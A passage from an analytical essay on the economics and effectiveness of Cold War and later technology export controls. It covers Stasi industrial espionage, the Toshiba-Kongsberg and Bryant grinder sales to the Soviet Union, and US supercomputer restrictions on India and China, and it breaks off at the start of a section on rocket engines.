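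The estimate grew before publication. The June 2017 working paper implies a loss of only about 6%. A later draft put it at 10.3%, according to *Industrial Espionage Reduced Productivity Gap* (2020), a note from the Washington think tank ITIF. Part of the increase may come from a change in capital's assumed share of income. The working paper used the same share for every industry, while the online appendix to Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* lists a separate share for each. Because nobody had such figures for East Germany, the appendix uses figures from the ten countries that joined the European Union in 2004. A range of 6% to 13% is a fairer summary than 13.3%.

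According to the 2017 working paper, West German productivity in electronics was 416% higher than East German productivity in 1989, or about five times as high. By the paper's estimate, the gap would have been 562% without espionage. Even with the Stasi's help, the gap had widened from 376% in 1972, so spying slowed East Germany's relative decline but did not reverse it.

That estimate is probably too high. The study also found that stolen information helped most in industries that were already close to the West German level. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gap, each item had about 12 times the effect it had in the quarter with the largest gap, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Engineers who are nearly at the frontier presumably know enough to use what they receive. Electronics had one of the widest gaps of the 16 industries, but the simulation behind the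 562% figure assumes that each item had the same average effect in every industry. It then multiplies that effect by the largest number of items any industry received.

From 1980 the Stasi graded stolen items on a five-point scale. Only 2.8% of the graded items earned the top mark, "very valuable", but they account for most of the measured benefit. Items in the middle grades, which make up the bulk of the material, had no detectable effect. Low-value items, however, seemed to help a little, so either the Stasi's graders missed some good material or the result is statistical noise.

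Theft also displaced domestic research. East German industries that received more stolen information later filed fewer patents, while West German patenting didn't change. The working paper's estimates account for this by assuming that East Germany would have done more research of its own without spies.

The analysis covers only 16 industries, so its results are sensitive to method. The appendix repeats it for output per worker, which requires no assumption about capital. The estimate is similar, but under a test designed for small numbers of groups, an estimate that large would arise by chance about one time in eight if spying had no effect. When the economists leave out electronics, the estimate falls by about a third and is no longer clearly different from zero. The direction of the effect is believable because it is the same in most versions of the analysis, but its size is much less certain.

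### From theft to the embargo

The value of stolen technology can overstate how much the embargo hurt East Germany. CoCom restricted listed goods and some know-how, but the Stasi took whatever it could get, including chemical processes and company secrets that no Western firm would have sold at any price, even without an embargo. East Germany was also short of Western currency, so it could not have afforded everything available under open trade.

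The benefit of spying can also understate the embargo's effect, because it counts only what East Germany recovered by breaking the rules and leaves out whatever the embargo kept out of the country. As in the Soviet case, stolen technology came without the seller's help, and theft reached only part of what East Germany wanted.

If spying was a substitute for forbidden trade, it should have been most valuable in industries where East Germany imported least compared with West Germany. Glitz and Meyersson tested this in their working paper and found no such pattern, though the test was the study's best chance to link the value of theft to trade barriers. They suggest that two effects cancelled out, because stolen know-how is worth more to a factory that can also import the right machines. That explanation is plausible. The test is also crude, since it counts all imports, and an industry could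 buy plenty of ordinary Western goods while the embargo blocked the one machine it needed.

On a simple average of the appendix's figures for the 16 industries, East German productivity grew by just under 4% every three years. At that pace, a loss of 13.3% equals roughly 11 years of growth, and the working paper's 6% equals about five. These delays are long mainly because East German productivity grew so slowly. The 13.3% figure would also mean that spying produced more than half of the productivity growth in East German industry over two decades, which is hard to believe and another reason to prefer the lower estimates.

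### The one-megabit chip

In 1986 the East German leadership commissioned a research centre in Dresden to develop a one-megabit memory chip with Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics company. The Stasi had a branch office on Zeiss Jena's premises. Between 1977 and 1989 it supplied the company with material worth more than 8 million West German marks.

On 27 November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of Zeiss Jena applied to the Stasi for "documents and samples of the 1-megabit chip." Robotron, a Dresden computer manufacturer, also placed an order. The historian Kristie Macrakis found some of the deliveries listed in SIRA, the Stasi's foreign intelligence database. An informant code-named Zelter delivered information on manufacturing highly integrated circuits on 27 May 1988 and a memory chip on 22 June. On 3 September another informant, Joker, acquired the technology for the 1-megabit chip. The Stasi recorded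 Biermann's order as partly met.

Erich Honecker, the East German leader, received the finished chip in a public ceremony on 12 September 1988. If the date in SIRA is right, Joker's delivery came nine days earlier, much too late to have helped. Even Zelter's material left the engineers only a few months to use it. Earlier deliveries may have mattered more, but the ones on record can't explain much of the design. *Speicherbaustein U61000C*, a note on the chip by the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum, a German computer museum, reports that some employees swapped the original for a similar chip just before the ceremony, and that one of them still has it.

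East Germany never mass-produced its one-megabit chip. According to the DDR Museum's *GDR 1 megabit memory chip*, the Dresden centre made only small quantities, at about 100 times the unit cost of the Western equivalent. Toshiba had been mass-producing its own version for two years and was already developing a four-megabit chip. When the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev asked at the unveiling when mass production would begin, his embarrassed hosts quickly led him away. East Germany's first working sample came more than two years after Toshiba's, since Toshiba must have had samples before it started mass production.

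The embargo was probably one reason, since East Germany could otherwise have bought production equipment along with the designs. But an earlier chip gives a good idea of what would have happened under open trade, because a Western-aligned supplier provided nearly everything for it.

*Out of Sight* (Zatlin, 2008), a study of the Stasi agent Gerhardt Ronneberger, describes how he bought chip technology from Toshiba as head of East Germany's electronics trading company. In 1985 he paid Toshiba 25 million West German marks for the equipment and know-how to make 256-kilobit memory chips, then the most advanced in the world, and Toshiba supplied both. After a 1987 scandal over its sales to the Soviet Union, Toshiba offered to refund 95% of the money if the East Germans destroyed the evidence. Ronneberger made copies of the chip templates, then broke up the copies and bathed them in acid in front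 of Toshiba's representatives, while East Germany kept the originals.

Toshiba's help was close to the kind of transfer that the Bucy Report had considered most effective, in which a willing seller provides equipment and instruction. Even so, each 256-kilobit chip cost more than 566 East German marks to make. Similar chips sold in Western Europe for the equivalent of 18 to 54 marks, so East Germany's production cost was 10 to 31 times the world price. The government sold the chips to its own factories for 17 marks and absorbed the loss. Zatlin blames the difficulty of building sterile production rooms and the bottlenecks of a planned economy. The embargo may have made both problems worse, but it can't be the main reason the chips cost so much, because East Germany had Toshiba's process and help.

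Ronneberger usually paid 30 to 80% above the going rate for embargoed goods. This premium was a direct cost of the embargo, but it was small compared with the cost of making the chips at home. East Germany could also buy older chips from suppliers outside CoCom. In July 1985 Ronneberger negotiated with a South Korean manufacturer for some 50,000 64-kilobit chips at about half the East German price. The manufacturer agreed to print an East German company's name on them. One of Ronneberger's colleagues let slip to the sellers that the main purpose was to "save face before the Politburo".

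### Success or failure?

The Stasi was good at collecting technology, but Macrakis argues in *Seduced by Secrets* that East Germany struggled to use it. She thinks the Stasi overestimated how much stolen technology could improve the country's own capabilities. Secrecy also hindered the work, because scientists need to share results and the Stasi needed to hide where they came from. As more money went into theft, East Germany's own research suffered. Zatlin agrees that espionage did not narrow the gap in chips. The country began mass-producing 16-bit processors about seven and a half years after the United States. *Kadersicherung*, Buthmann's study of Carl Zeiss Jena, describes a more direct way the Stasi could harm the industry, as the Stasi's obsession with security damaged the selection and motivation of staff.

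Glitz and Meyersson know this argument and still conclude that the programme "can by all means be viewed as a success". They and Macrakis disagree mostly because they compare the results with different things. Macrakis compares East Germany with its leaders' goal of becoming a world leader in computing, while the economists compare it with an East Germany that had no spies. If spying only slowed the rate at which the country fell behind in electronics, the programme failed by Macrakis's standard but succeeded by the economists'.

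They also count different costs. The Stasi's foreign intelligence arm had an operating budget of about 31 million marks a year in the late 1980s, a little over half of it in East German currency, so almost any benefit to industry would exceed the cost of spying. But industry needs factories to make use of stolen secrets, and East Germany spent 14 billion West German marks on its microelectronics industry with poor results. The Stasi itself put the benefit of its spying at a little over 1.5 billion East German marks a year by the end of the 1980s. At the unofficial exchange rate, that is about a twentieth of the figure in the 2017 working paper, even though intelligence services don't usually understate their own value. The Stasi may have counted only direct savings, while the economists tried to capture every effect on output.

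Macrakis has the better case on chips, but Glitz and Meyersson are probably right that the thefts helped industry as a whole. Her evidence comes mostly from computing, where East Germany was too far behind to make good use of what it stole. Neither side's evidence settles what copying did to East German research in the long run. Glitz and Meyersson's model measures a drop in patents over the next three years, but not the slower loss of skill among engineers who spend their careers working from other people's designs. They raise the possibility that dependence on stolen technology contributed to the poor performance of East German industry after reunification in 1990, when the stolen information stopped coming and its companies had to compete with Western firms that had been doing their own research for decades.

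## Machine tools sold to the Soviet Union: missile bearings and submarine propellers

The Stasi mostly delivered information, which East German engineers then had to turn into products. Soviet buyers sometimes obtained the actual production machines, and two of these purchases became notorious in Washington. In 1972 the US government licensed the sale of American grinders for making miniature ball bearings, and critics later blamed them for the accuracy of Soviet nuclear missiles. In the early 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company illegally supplied milling machines for ship propellers, which US officials blamed for quieter Soviet submarines. Everyone agrees that the machines arrived, but not on how much longer the Soviet Union would have needed to get good bearings and quiet propellers without them.

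### Grinders for missile bearings

A ballistic missile navigates using gyroscopes, spinning wheels that keep pointing in one direction while the missile turns around them. If a gyroscope's bearings are slightly uneven, it drifts, the guidance system miscalculates where the missile is heading, and the warhead lands further from its target. Commercial aircraft use similar bearings, so the machines that make the bearings are dual-use.

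In August 1972, after much internal debate, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 168 precision grinders from the Bryant Grinder Corporation of Vermont. Less than a year later, the Soviet Union began flight-testing missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at its own target. According to Gustafson's *Selling the Russians the Rope?* (1981), a study for the RAND Corporation, critics charged that the Soviet Union could not have put the new missiles into production without the imported machines. The critics included a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency.

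The intelligence agencies disagreed. They concluded that the grinders had arrived too late to fill a crucial gap in those missiles, and that Soviet factories already had similar machines from suppliers outside the United States. Bryant's grinders weren't the best on the market, since some American firms were using Japanese ones. A Soviet newspaper gave Bryant's price as $75,000 each, which would make the whole order worth about $12.6 million. The newspaper also put Soviet spending on machine tools for instrument bearings at 215 million roubles between 1971 and 1975. If both figures are right, the Bryant order was about a twentieth of that spending at the official exchange rate.

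The Soviet Union had also been making such bearings for a long time. The Russian manufacturer OK-Loza traces its history to an order Stalin signed in May 1949 for precision bearings for rocket gyroscopes. In 1976 Edwin Speaker of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that Soviet missiles had flown with reasonably good gyroscopes before the sale. He thought the difficulty was making enough good bearings. Even American manufacturers rejected about nine out of ten bearing sets as not good enough for a missile.

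A factory with worse machines can reach the same quality by making more bearings and rejecting more of them. A CIA report, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), concluded that Soviet grinders could probably have produced bearings of the required quality over a long period, with an abnormally high rejection rate, and that the imported machines brought volume production sooner. The Office of Technology Assessment had used the imported grinders as its example of civilian technology that may give a buyer an ability it would otherwise lack. They fit better in another of its categories, technology that makes an existing ability cheaper or more efficient.

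The missiles were also less accurate than Washington believed. The usual measure is circular error probable, the radius of the circle in which half of the warheads land. US intelligence first put this at about 470 metres for the new missiles and later at about 400. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, found Soviet documents that give 650 to 700 metres. American analysts credited the improved versions that entered service in 1979 with 220 to 280 metres, but Soviet flight tests showed about 400. No Soviet missile with an accuracy of 220 metres was in service until 1988, so the grinders could not have produced the accuracy in the American estimates.

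Bryant's grinders may still have contributed to the real improvement in accuracy, from about 700 metres to about 400. They had presumably been running for several years when the improved missiles first flew in October 1977, and Soviet engineers had concentrated on the guidance system and the stage that releases the warheads. But other imported grinders were running too, and a better guidance design can improve accuracy without better bearings. *Hard Then, Harder Now* calls it likely that the sale let the Soviet Union improve its missile guidance, and cites Gustafson, who was more sceptical. He accepted that Western grinders in general might have had a military benefit, but ruled out Bryant's because they arrived too late. His conclusion seems right for the missiles of 1974–75 but too confident for those of 1979.

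### Milling machines for submarine propellers

Propeller noise can reveal a submarine. The National Interest's *Russia's Victor III* explains that a turning blade creates pockets of low pressure in the water, which form bubbles that collapse behind it with a pop that listeners can detect. Engineers call this cavitation. A well-designed blade reduces the noise with less loss of speed, but its twisted surface changes slope from point to point. A machine that can move and tilt its cutter in many directions at once can follow that surface closely, while a simpler one leaves more of the finishing to be done by hand.

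Soviet buyers began looking in Japan for a machine to mill submarine propellers in 1980, according to The Christian Science Monitor. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office, which then approached Toshiba Machine. In April 1981 Toshiba Machine, which was 50.8% owned by the electronics company Toshiba, agreed to supply four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each stood two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape propellers 30 feet across. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, provided the computers that controlled them. A second deal in April 1983 added four more machines for $10.7 million.

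CoCom prohibited the sale of machine tools that could move along three or more axes independently. The first four machines had nine axes and the second four had five. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that the first batch was a permitted two-axis model for a civilian electric power project in Leningrad, and it disguised the second batch as drilling machines. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its computers were for simpler equipment. Galeev and Sastry call the case shameless because the companies shipped everything directly instead of through a third country.

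Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviet Union similar machines in breach of CoCom's rules. A company that refuses a sale its competitors are willing to make loses the contract and denies the buyer very little. The French government later defended the sales by arguing that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits, that détente had been in vogue at the time, and that CoCom did not work very well anyway. The last argument is partly circular, because sales like these made CoCom work badly. The United States' own requests for exceptions, including the one for Bryant, also encouraged other members to ask for more.

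Two accounts explain how the Toshiba sale came to light, and both may be true. In one, an employee of Wako Koeki tried to blackmail colleagues and Toshiba Machine, then reported the sale to CoCom in Paris. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change to the sale. Toshiba then hired a New York law firm to investigate. According to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, the firm's 1987 report described secret meetings, silenced whistle-blowers and burned records. The lawyers found that Toshiba Machine's top management had authorised the sales, a conclusion that favoured Toshiba, the parent company that had hired them.

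Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, a penalty King's College London values at more than $100 million. Executives at both companies resigned. In March 1988 a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that the charges covered only the parts and software supplied later, because the three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had run out. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

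Congress wanted more than this, and one member smashed a Toshiba radio in public. Its 1988 trade act banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and barred both parent companies from federal contracts for the same period, with exceptions. Toshiba, the parent company, could still sell to American consumers, although Galeev and Sastry write that Washington fully banned Toshiba products. The act also directed that future offenders lose access to the US market for two to five years.

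### Why the submarines became quieter

In a footnote, the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) gives the official American view that the Soviet Union used the machines to mass-produce quiet propellers, which substantially reduced the US Navy's ability to track Soviet submarines and surface ships. The main text makes a weaker claim, listing the machines among acquisitions that "may have removed key manufacturing bottlenecks."

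Toshiba's machines arrived too late to explain all of the quieting of Soviet submarines. The Victor III class, which entered service in the late 1970s, was already significantly quieter than its predecessors, according to The National Interest's *The Soviet Navy Had Help in Building This Submarine* (2020). Technicians had installed two of Toshiba's nine-axis machines in Leningrad by December 1983, and the five-axis machines were working by late 1984. The French machines might explain part of the earlier improvement, if the French government was right that its firms made the sales during détente. In its own defence, Toshiba claimed in September 1987 that French equipment for submarine propellers was already in the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. The company had an obvious motive for saying so, but the French government's excuses amount to an admission that French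 firms had made sales.

The strongest case for Toshiba's influence is the Akula class. The National Interest's *Russia's Akula-Class Submarines Were Stealth Sharks (Thanks to Japan)* dates its launch to 1985 and describes it as able to pass almost undetected between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where NATO listened for Soviet submarines. The first two machines could have cut its propellers by then, but they came much too late to influence the rest of the design, which engineers must have settled years earlier. A better propeller also does nothing about noise from pumps, gears and turbines. But a navy can change a propeller far more easily than a hull, so the machines could have made older submarines quieter fairly quickly.

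Soviet designers also had a new reason to care about noise. For a long time, said Ira Dyer of MIT, they "didn't seem to give a damn". John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1967, and his spy ring operated until 1985. USNI News' *John Walker Spy Ring* (2014) reports that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger concluded the ring had given Moscow data on American weapons and sensors and had led to significant Soviet gains in naval warfare. Soviet commanders probably learned from the material how easily the US Navy could hear their submarines. Some naval circles supposedly called the Victor III boats "Walker submarines". The nickname is weak evidence, but the timing fits, because Walker had been spying for about a decade when the quieter boats appeared.

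Most likely, Walker's secrets helped persuade the Soviet navy to make its submarines quieter, Soviet engineers made much of the progress themselves, and the imported machines then let factories produce good propellers faster and in larger numbers. Nobody has shown how many years the machines saved.

Most estimates of the damage don't account for this problem. King's College London reports allegations that the sale made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter and did between $1 billion and $100 billion of damage to the US Navy in 1980s prices, but it doesn't name anyone who made the calculation. The top of that range is 100 times the bottom, which is too wide to be of much use. A serious estimate would multiply the cost of restoring the navy's ability to find Soviet submarines by the share of the loss that the machines caused, but no one knows that share. The sale could still have been a terrible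 deal for the West, because the eight machines sold for $28.1 million, and a tenth of the lowest damage figure would be more than three times that.

### Controlling the machine or the product

A grinder, an example of what the Bucy Report called "keystone" equipment, makes bearings for years, while a finished bearing goes into one gyroscope. With both the bearing grinders and the propeller machines, the Soviet Union seems to have gained mainly higher output rather than a new ability. Higher output matters a great deal to a country building thousands of warheads, but much less for a weapon needed only in small numbers, since skilled workers can finish the parts by hand.

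These machines are so productive that export controls on them are also harder to enforce. The CIA judged in its 1982 report that a few grinders, American or foreign, would have been enough to meet all of the Soviet missile designers' needs. An embargo that stopped nine out of ten grinders might therefore have made no difference to the missiles, whereas stopping the same share of finished bearings would have caused serious shortages. Refusing to export Bryant's 168 grinders would have achieved little if the factories with military orders already had a handful from somewhere else.

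Complicated machines need parts and software after delivery, which gives the seller's government a second chance to restrict their use. Kongsberg signed a five-year service agreement, and the suppliers were still adjusting the software in Leningrad in 1984. Cutting off that support might have limited the damage, but only if the authorities had discovered the sale within a year or two.

A buyer can also learn to build the machines. In the late 1960s Bryant's president toured the Ilyich factory in Leningrad, the main Soviet manufacturer of such grinders, and reportedly told the staff that even a full set of Bryant's drawings would not help them. In 1971, the year before Washington approved the big order, Soviet planners decided to try to build the grinders anyway. By about 1974 the factory had two Bryants, two exact copies and two grinders of its own design ready for a government commission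 to test, and all six passed. Gustafson, who pieced this together from the Soviet press, credits high-level political backing, extra money and help from research institutes. The sale did not start the Soviet effort or remove the need for it. Soviet newspapers had reason to exaggerate, but by their count Leningrad's factories made 53 of the new grinders by 1977 and 234 in 1979 alone, more than Bryant had sold in the 1972 deal.

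## Supercomputers refused to India in the 1980s and to China in 2015

When India tried to buy an American supercomputer in the mid-1980s, officials in Washington feared that the machine would help India design nuclear weapons, or that Soviet engineers would get to use it. Although India was not a rival of the United States, the case is useful for studying delay. India's best computers in the late 1980s had a peak speed below 10 megaflops (10 million arithmetic operations a second), so its later gains are fairly easy to identify and date.

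In 2015, by contrast, China already had the world's fastest computer, which ran on Intel processors, when the US government stopped Intel from supplying more.

### Which Cray India got

President Reagan promised India more high technology in 1985. India wanted at least two supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. Negotiators were deadlocked over safeguards for a year before reaching a tentative deal in December 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*.

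India had asked for the X-MP/24, a two-processor machine from the American manufacturer Cray Research. In October 1987 Washington agreed to sell it the one-processor X-MP/14 for $20 million, the Los Angeles Times reported in *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The next month an Indian minister told parliament that the two models contained the same technology and identical processors (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A*, 1987). He had an obvious reason to play down the difference. But if he was right, the United States withheld only capacity, and an engineer could have learned as much about Cray's design from the smaller machine.

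America did sell India a Cray, so the common story that it refused is only half true. The conditions on the sale probably mattered more than the missing processor. American security staff watched over the machine at the weather centre in New Delhi until 1994, according to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray*. In 1992 the Indian press reported that the centre had turned away aeronautical engineers with urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray's staff cited this as proof that the safeguards worked. Washington may also have allowed the second processor after all, because Ahmed's *C-Dac, Cray Vie For Computer Deal* calls the installed machine an X-MP/216, which in Cray's numbering would have two processors.

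A second sale failed completely. Cray built a $10 million machine in about 1990 for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but the Bush administration spent two years arguing over how to keep it away from weapons designers and never settled the dispute. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, reports that India gave up waiting in December 1992. By then the technology was 11 years old and Cray couldn't find another buyer, so it used the computer to test spare parts.

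### PARAM

The United States and Japan made nearly all of the world's supercomputers, and in 1984 they agreed to coordinate sales to other countries. India therefore had no foreign supplier for a complete machine. In 1987 it decided to build its own. In August 1988 it founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) with a three-year budget of about $12 million, which was less than the price of the one-processor Cray.

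Patnaik, in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, names the delays in getting the Cray as the major motive for India to build its own parallel computers, along with a belief that it had the talent to do without the Cray. He worked at the institute waiting for the second Cray, so he knew the frustration at first hand. The timing fits his account, although India founded C-DAC ten months after Washington approved the first sale. Four other Indian organisations also built parallel computers.

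A Cray got its speed from a few very fast processors, while C-DAC connected many slow ones, which let it use chips that anyone could buy. These were transputers, which the British company INMOS designed to be linked together. C-DAC's engineers showed a 64-processor prototype in 1990 and finished the full PARAM 8000, with 256 processors, in August 1991, on time and within budget. C-DAC developed everything except the processors itself, which took more than 300 person-years for this machine and its successor.

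Its peak speed was easily higher than that of the Cray that India had first asked for. Each X-MP processor could complete two operations every 8.5 nanoseconds, according to NCAR's *CRI Cray X-MP*, a history by the American atmospheric research centre that owned one:

2 operations ÷ 8.5 nanoseconds ≈ 235 megaflops per processor

The X-MP/14 therefore had a peak of about 235 megaflops and the X-MP/24 about 470. The PARAM 8000 had 256 processors of 4.25 megaflops each, for a peak of nearly 1,100. But Patnaik puts PARAM at only 100 to 200 megaflops on real programs, because processors that share a problem spend much of their time waiting for each other's results. Crays also fell short of their peak on real programs, but an X-MP/24 that reached half its peak would still have beaten PARAM. PARAM's speed in practice was probably closer to the X-MP/14's, and scientists had to rewrite their programs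 to use PARAM.

This makes some of the later claims hard to accept. Auerbach reports that the latest PARAM in 1993 was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that Bangalore had ordered, presumably in peak speed. India's own forecasters were more cautious. *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (Down To Earth, 1994) reports that the government ordered an Indian parallel computer for them in 1994 as a standby for the Cray.

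PARAM, priced at $350,000, had found 14 buyers by early 1993, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia. Lisa Kjaer of Cray's Washington office complained that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American manufacturers. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the Indian machine vindicated the policy, arguing that a man's ability to make his own pistol is no reason to sell him an assault rifle. Kjaer is right about the lost sales, but Milhollin also has a point, because India had to spend three years building a mediocre supercomputer.

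The controls delayed some Indian users longer than others. The forecasters waited about two years for Washington's approval. The engineers who couldn't use the weather Cray had to wait for PARAM. If India could have bought an X-MP freely in 1986, the controls delayed the engineers by about five years, although even without controls they might have had to wait behind the forecasters for time on it. After 1991 they had computers with no foreign guards and no conditions on use. One of the four other builders of Indian supercomputers was the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the kind of user the safeguards were meant to keep out.

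### A speed limit that had to keep rising

American officials decided which computers to control by their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They calculated this figure from the machine's design, and it depended mostly on the processor's clock speed. Exporters needed a licence for any computer above a threshold, which varied by country. The table shows the thresholds for China, Russia and India, taken from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) and from reports by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

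| Date | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit rose from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS in ten years, which is equivalent to doubling every year. Officials had little choice but to raise it, because ordinary products kept exceeding it. They set it at 28,000 in August 2000 because manufacturers expected to sell eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 within months. By 2004 a typical new desktop was rated at between 6,000 and 12,000, so under the 1996 rules a Chinese army office would have needed an American licence to buy one.

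Clusters were a worse problem because a buyer could link ordinary computers, none of which needed a licence, into a system far above the threshold. In December 2000, GAO found that people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit, from readily available parts. It called the control system ineffective. Its report included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, which had shown with PARAM nine years earlier that this approach could work.

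GAO was less sure in August 2002 that clusters had made the controls pointless. It criticised the increase to 190,000 partly because some countries had struggled to build such computers themselves. The State Department thought that clusters had made control impossible, while a Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster does not match a single machine of the same rated speed. Specialists at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory had explained why in 2000. A cluster is fairly easy to assemble, but without a manufacturer's software someone has to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data around by hand. In 2002 the controls probably still meant extra time and labour for a weapons laboratory, but they could no longer keep its computers below any particular speed.

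The evidence given for the last increase was also weak. The computer industry had told officials that servers with 32 Intel processors would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies the government had named as suppliers and found that only one, Unisys, was making them.

Still, the threshold blocked very few exports by then. In 2001 exporters applied for 16 licences for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and the Commerce Department approved 15, including six for China. The Pentagon could do 98% of its military computing on machines at or below 190,000 MTOPS. Foreign buyers also evaded the rules. Russia's nuclear weapons designers got 16 IBM computers without a licence, and a Chinese military research institute in Changsha bought a computer from a dealer in Hong Kong. In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to replace MTOPS with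 a better measure of speed, but this did not solve the problem of clusters.

### The ban on Intel processors

In February 2015 the United States restricted sales to particular buyers instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) named China's National University of Defense Technology and three supercomputing centres. The university had used American processors to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, which the bureau believed China was using for nuclear weapons work. Exporters now needed a licence to supply the four organisations with any item covered by US export rules, and applications were reviewed case by case.

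Since June 2013, Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou had led the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of equations. It reached 34 petaflops (a petaflop is a billion megaflops) with Intel's Xeon Phi chips and ordinary Intel processors. Its operators planned to install newer Xeon Phis, which would probably have raised its speed to around 100 petaflops. *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* (Feldman, 2016) dates the American embargo on these chips to April 2015.

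In June 2016 another Chinese computer, Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, took first place with 93 petaflops. Its 40,960 SW26010 processors had 260 cores each, and TOP500's *Highlights* (2016) describes them as designed and built in China. Many people concluded from the order of events that the ban had pushed China into making its own chip.

The dates rule it out. *Cooperative Computing Techniques for a Deeply Fused and Heterogeneous Many-Core Processor Architecture* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2015) describes a chip with four managing cores and 256 computing cores, the same layout as the SW26010. The paper was submitted in November 2013, revised in October 2014 and published in January 2015, a month before the first US restrictions. The team had already tested a full prototype and finished the physical design of a test chip. *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2016) cites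 this paper as the source for the SW26010's architecture.

Sunway BlueLight, an earlier computer from the same organisation, already ran on Chinese 16-core processors when it ranked 14th in the world in November 2011, according to TOP500's *National Supercomputing Center in Jinan*. The government paid for TaihuLight under its five-year plan for 2011–2015, and China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *Independent & Controllable "Sunway TaihuLight" Crowned as World's Fastest Supercomputer* (2016) puts its installation at the end of 2015. The eight months between the embargo and the installation were far too short to design a processor, make 40,960 of them and assemble the machine. Feldman also thinks the embargo probably didn't affect TaihuLight's schedule, though he believes it led China to put more effort into such chips afterwards.

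Fear of a future ban may have been one reason for developing the chip. The ministry's title praises the computer as "independent and controllable", and a government that expects to lose its foreign suppliers has good reason to pay for a domestic supplier. If so, American export policy in general was one cause of the chip, though this claim is more modest and much harder to test.

The chip also depended more on foreign technology than the title suggests. Zheng and colleagues built their prototype from 374 programmable chips made by two American companies, Altera and Xilinx. TaihuLight's main weakness was its memory, which was slightly smaller than that of a Japanese computer about a ninth as fast. Moving software to it was also laborious, and Fu and colleagues had to rework an atmospheric model with half a million lines of code. But TaihuLight was good for much more than winning rankings.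 It ran serious scientific programs, one of them at almost 40 petaflops.

### What the ban delayed

The defence university eventually replaced Tianhe-2's Xeon Phis with its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and the upgraded computer appeared in the June 2018 ranking at 61 petaflops. The Intel upgrade would probably have come before TaihuLight, so the ban delayed Tianhe-2 by roughly two to three years, though some of that may have been ordinary lateness. China as a whole lost much less time, because TaihuLight was available from the end of 2015, at least to scientists who could rewrite their programs for it.

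The ban could affect Tianhe-2 because it covered processors. India had got around the limits on complete machines by importing processors, and a ban on those imports would probably have stopped PARAM. China avoided most of the damage because it had been funding a second line of processors for years.

TaihuLight kept first place until June 2018, when the American computer Summit overtook it. TaihuLight was still 24th in November 2025 with its original hardware, according to Lafayette, in *National Supercomputing Centre and Sunway TaihuLight*. The published ranking is no longer good evidence of how far behind China is, because it includes only machines whose owners submit results. By 2021 China reportedly had two computers about ten times as fast as TaihuLight, and their owners kept them off the list.

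In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) added seven more Chinese organisations to the Entity List, including the Wuxi centre and the Shanghai design centre that had developed the SW26010. The United States was now trying to restrict China's ability to produce processors as well as its access to American ones, and it extended this approach to AI chips the following year.

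## Rocket engines for India and satellites for China, 1992–2014

In January 1991, India's space agency signed a contract for Soviet rocket engines and the know-how to make them. The United States persuaded Russia to withhold the know-how, and India did not fly a working engine of its own until 2014. China already had large rockets, so the United States tried to slow their development by preventing them from launching foreign satellites. American satellite makers complained that this policy hurt their business.

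### Why a satellite launcher counts as a missile

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent. In April 1987 the United States and the other Group of Seven countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal agreement to limit exports of both missiles and space launchers. Its strictest category covers any complete rocket that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km, and the MTCR website lists space launchers there alongside ballistic missiles. The category also includes rocket stages and large engines. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, members consider each sale of these items under their own laws, with a strong presumption of refusal.

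For engines, the limit is a total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) of 1,100 kilonewton-seconds. India wanted an engine with a thrust of about 73.5 kilonewtons that would burn for 720 seconds:

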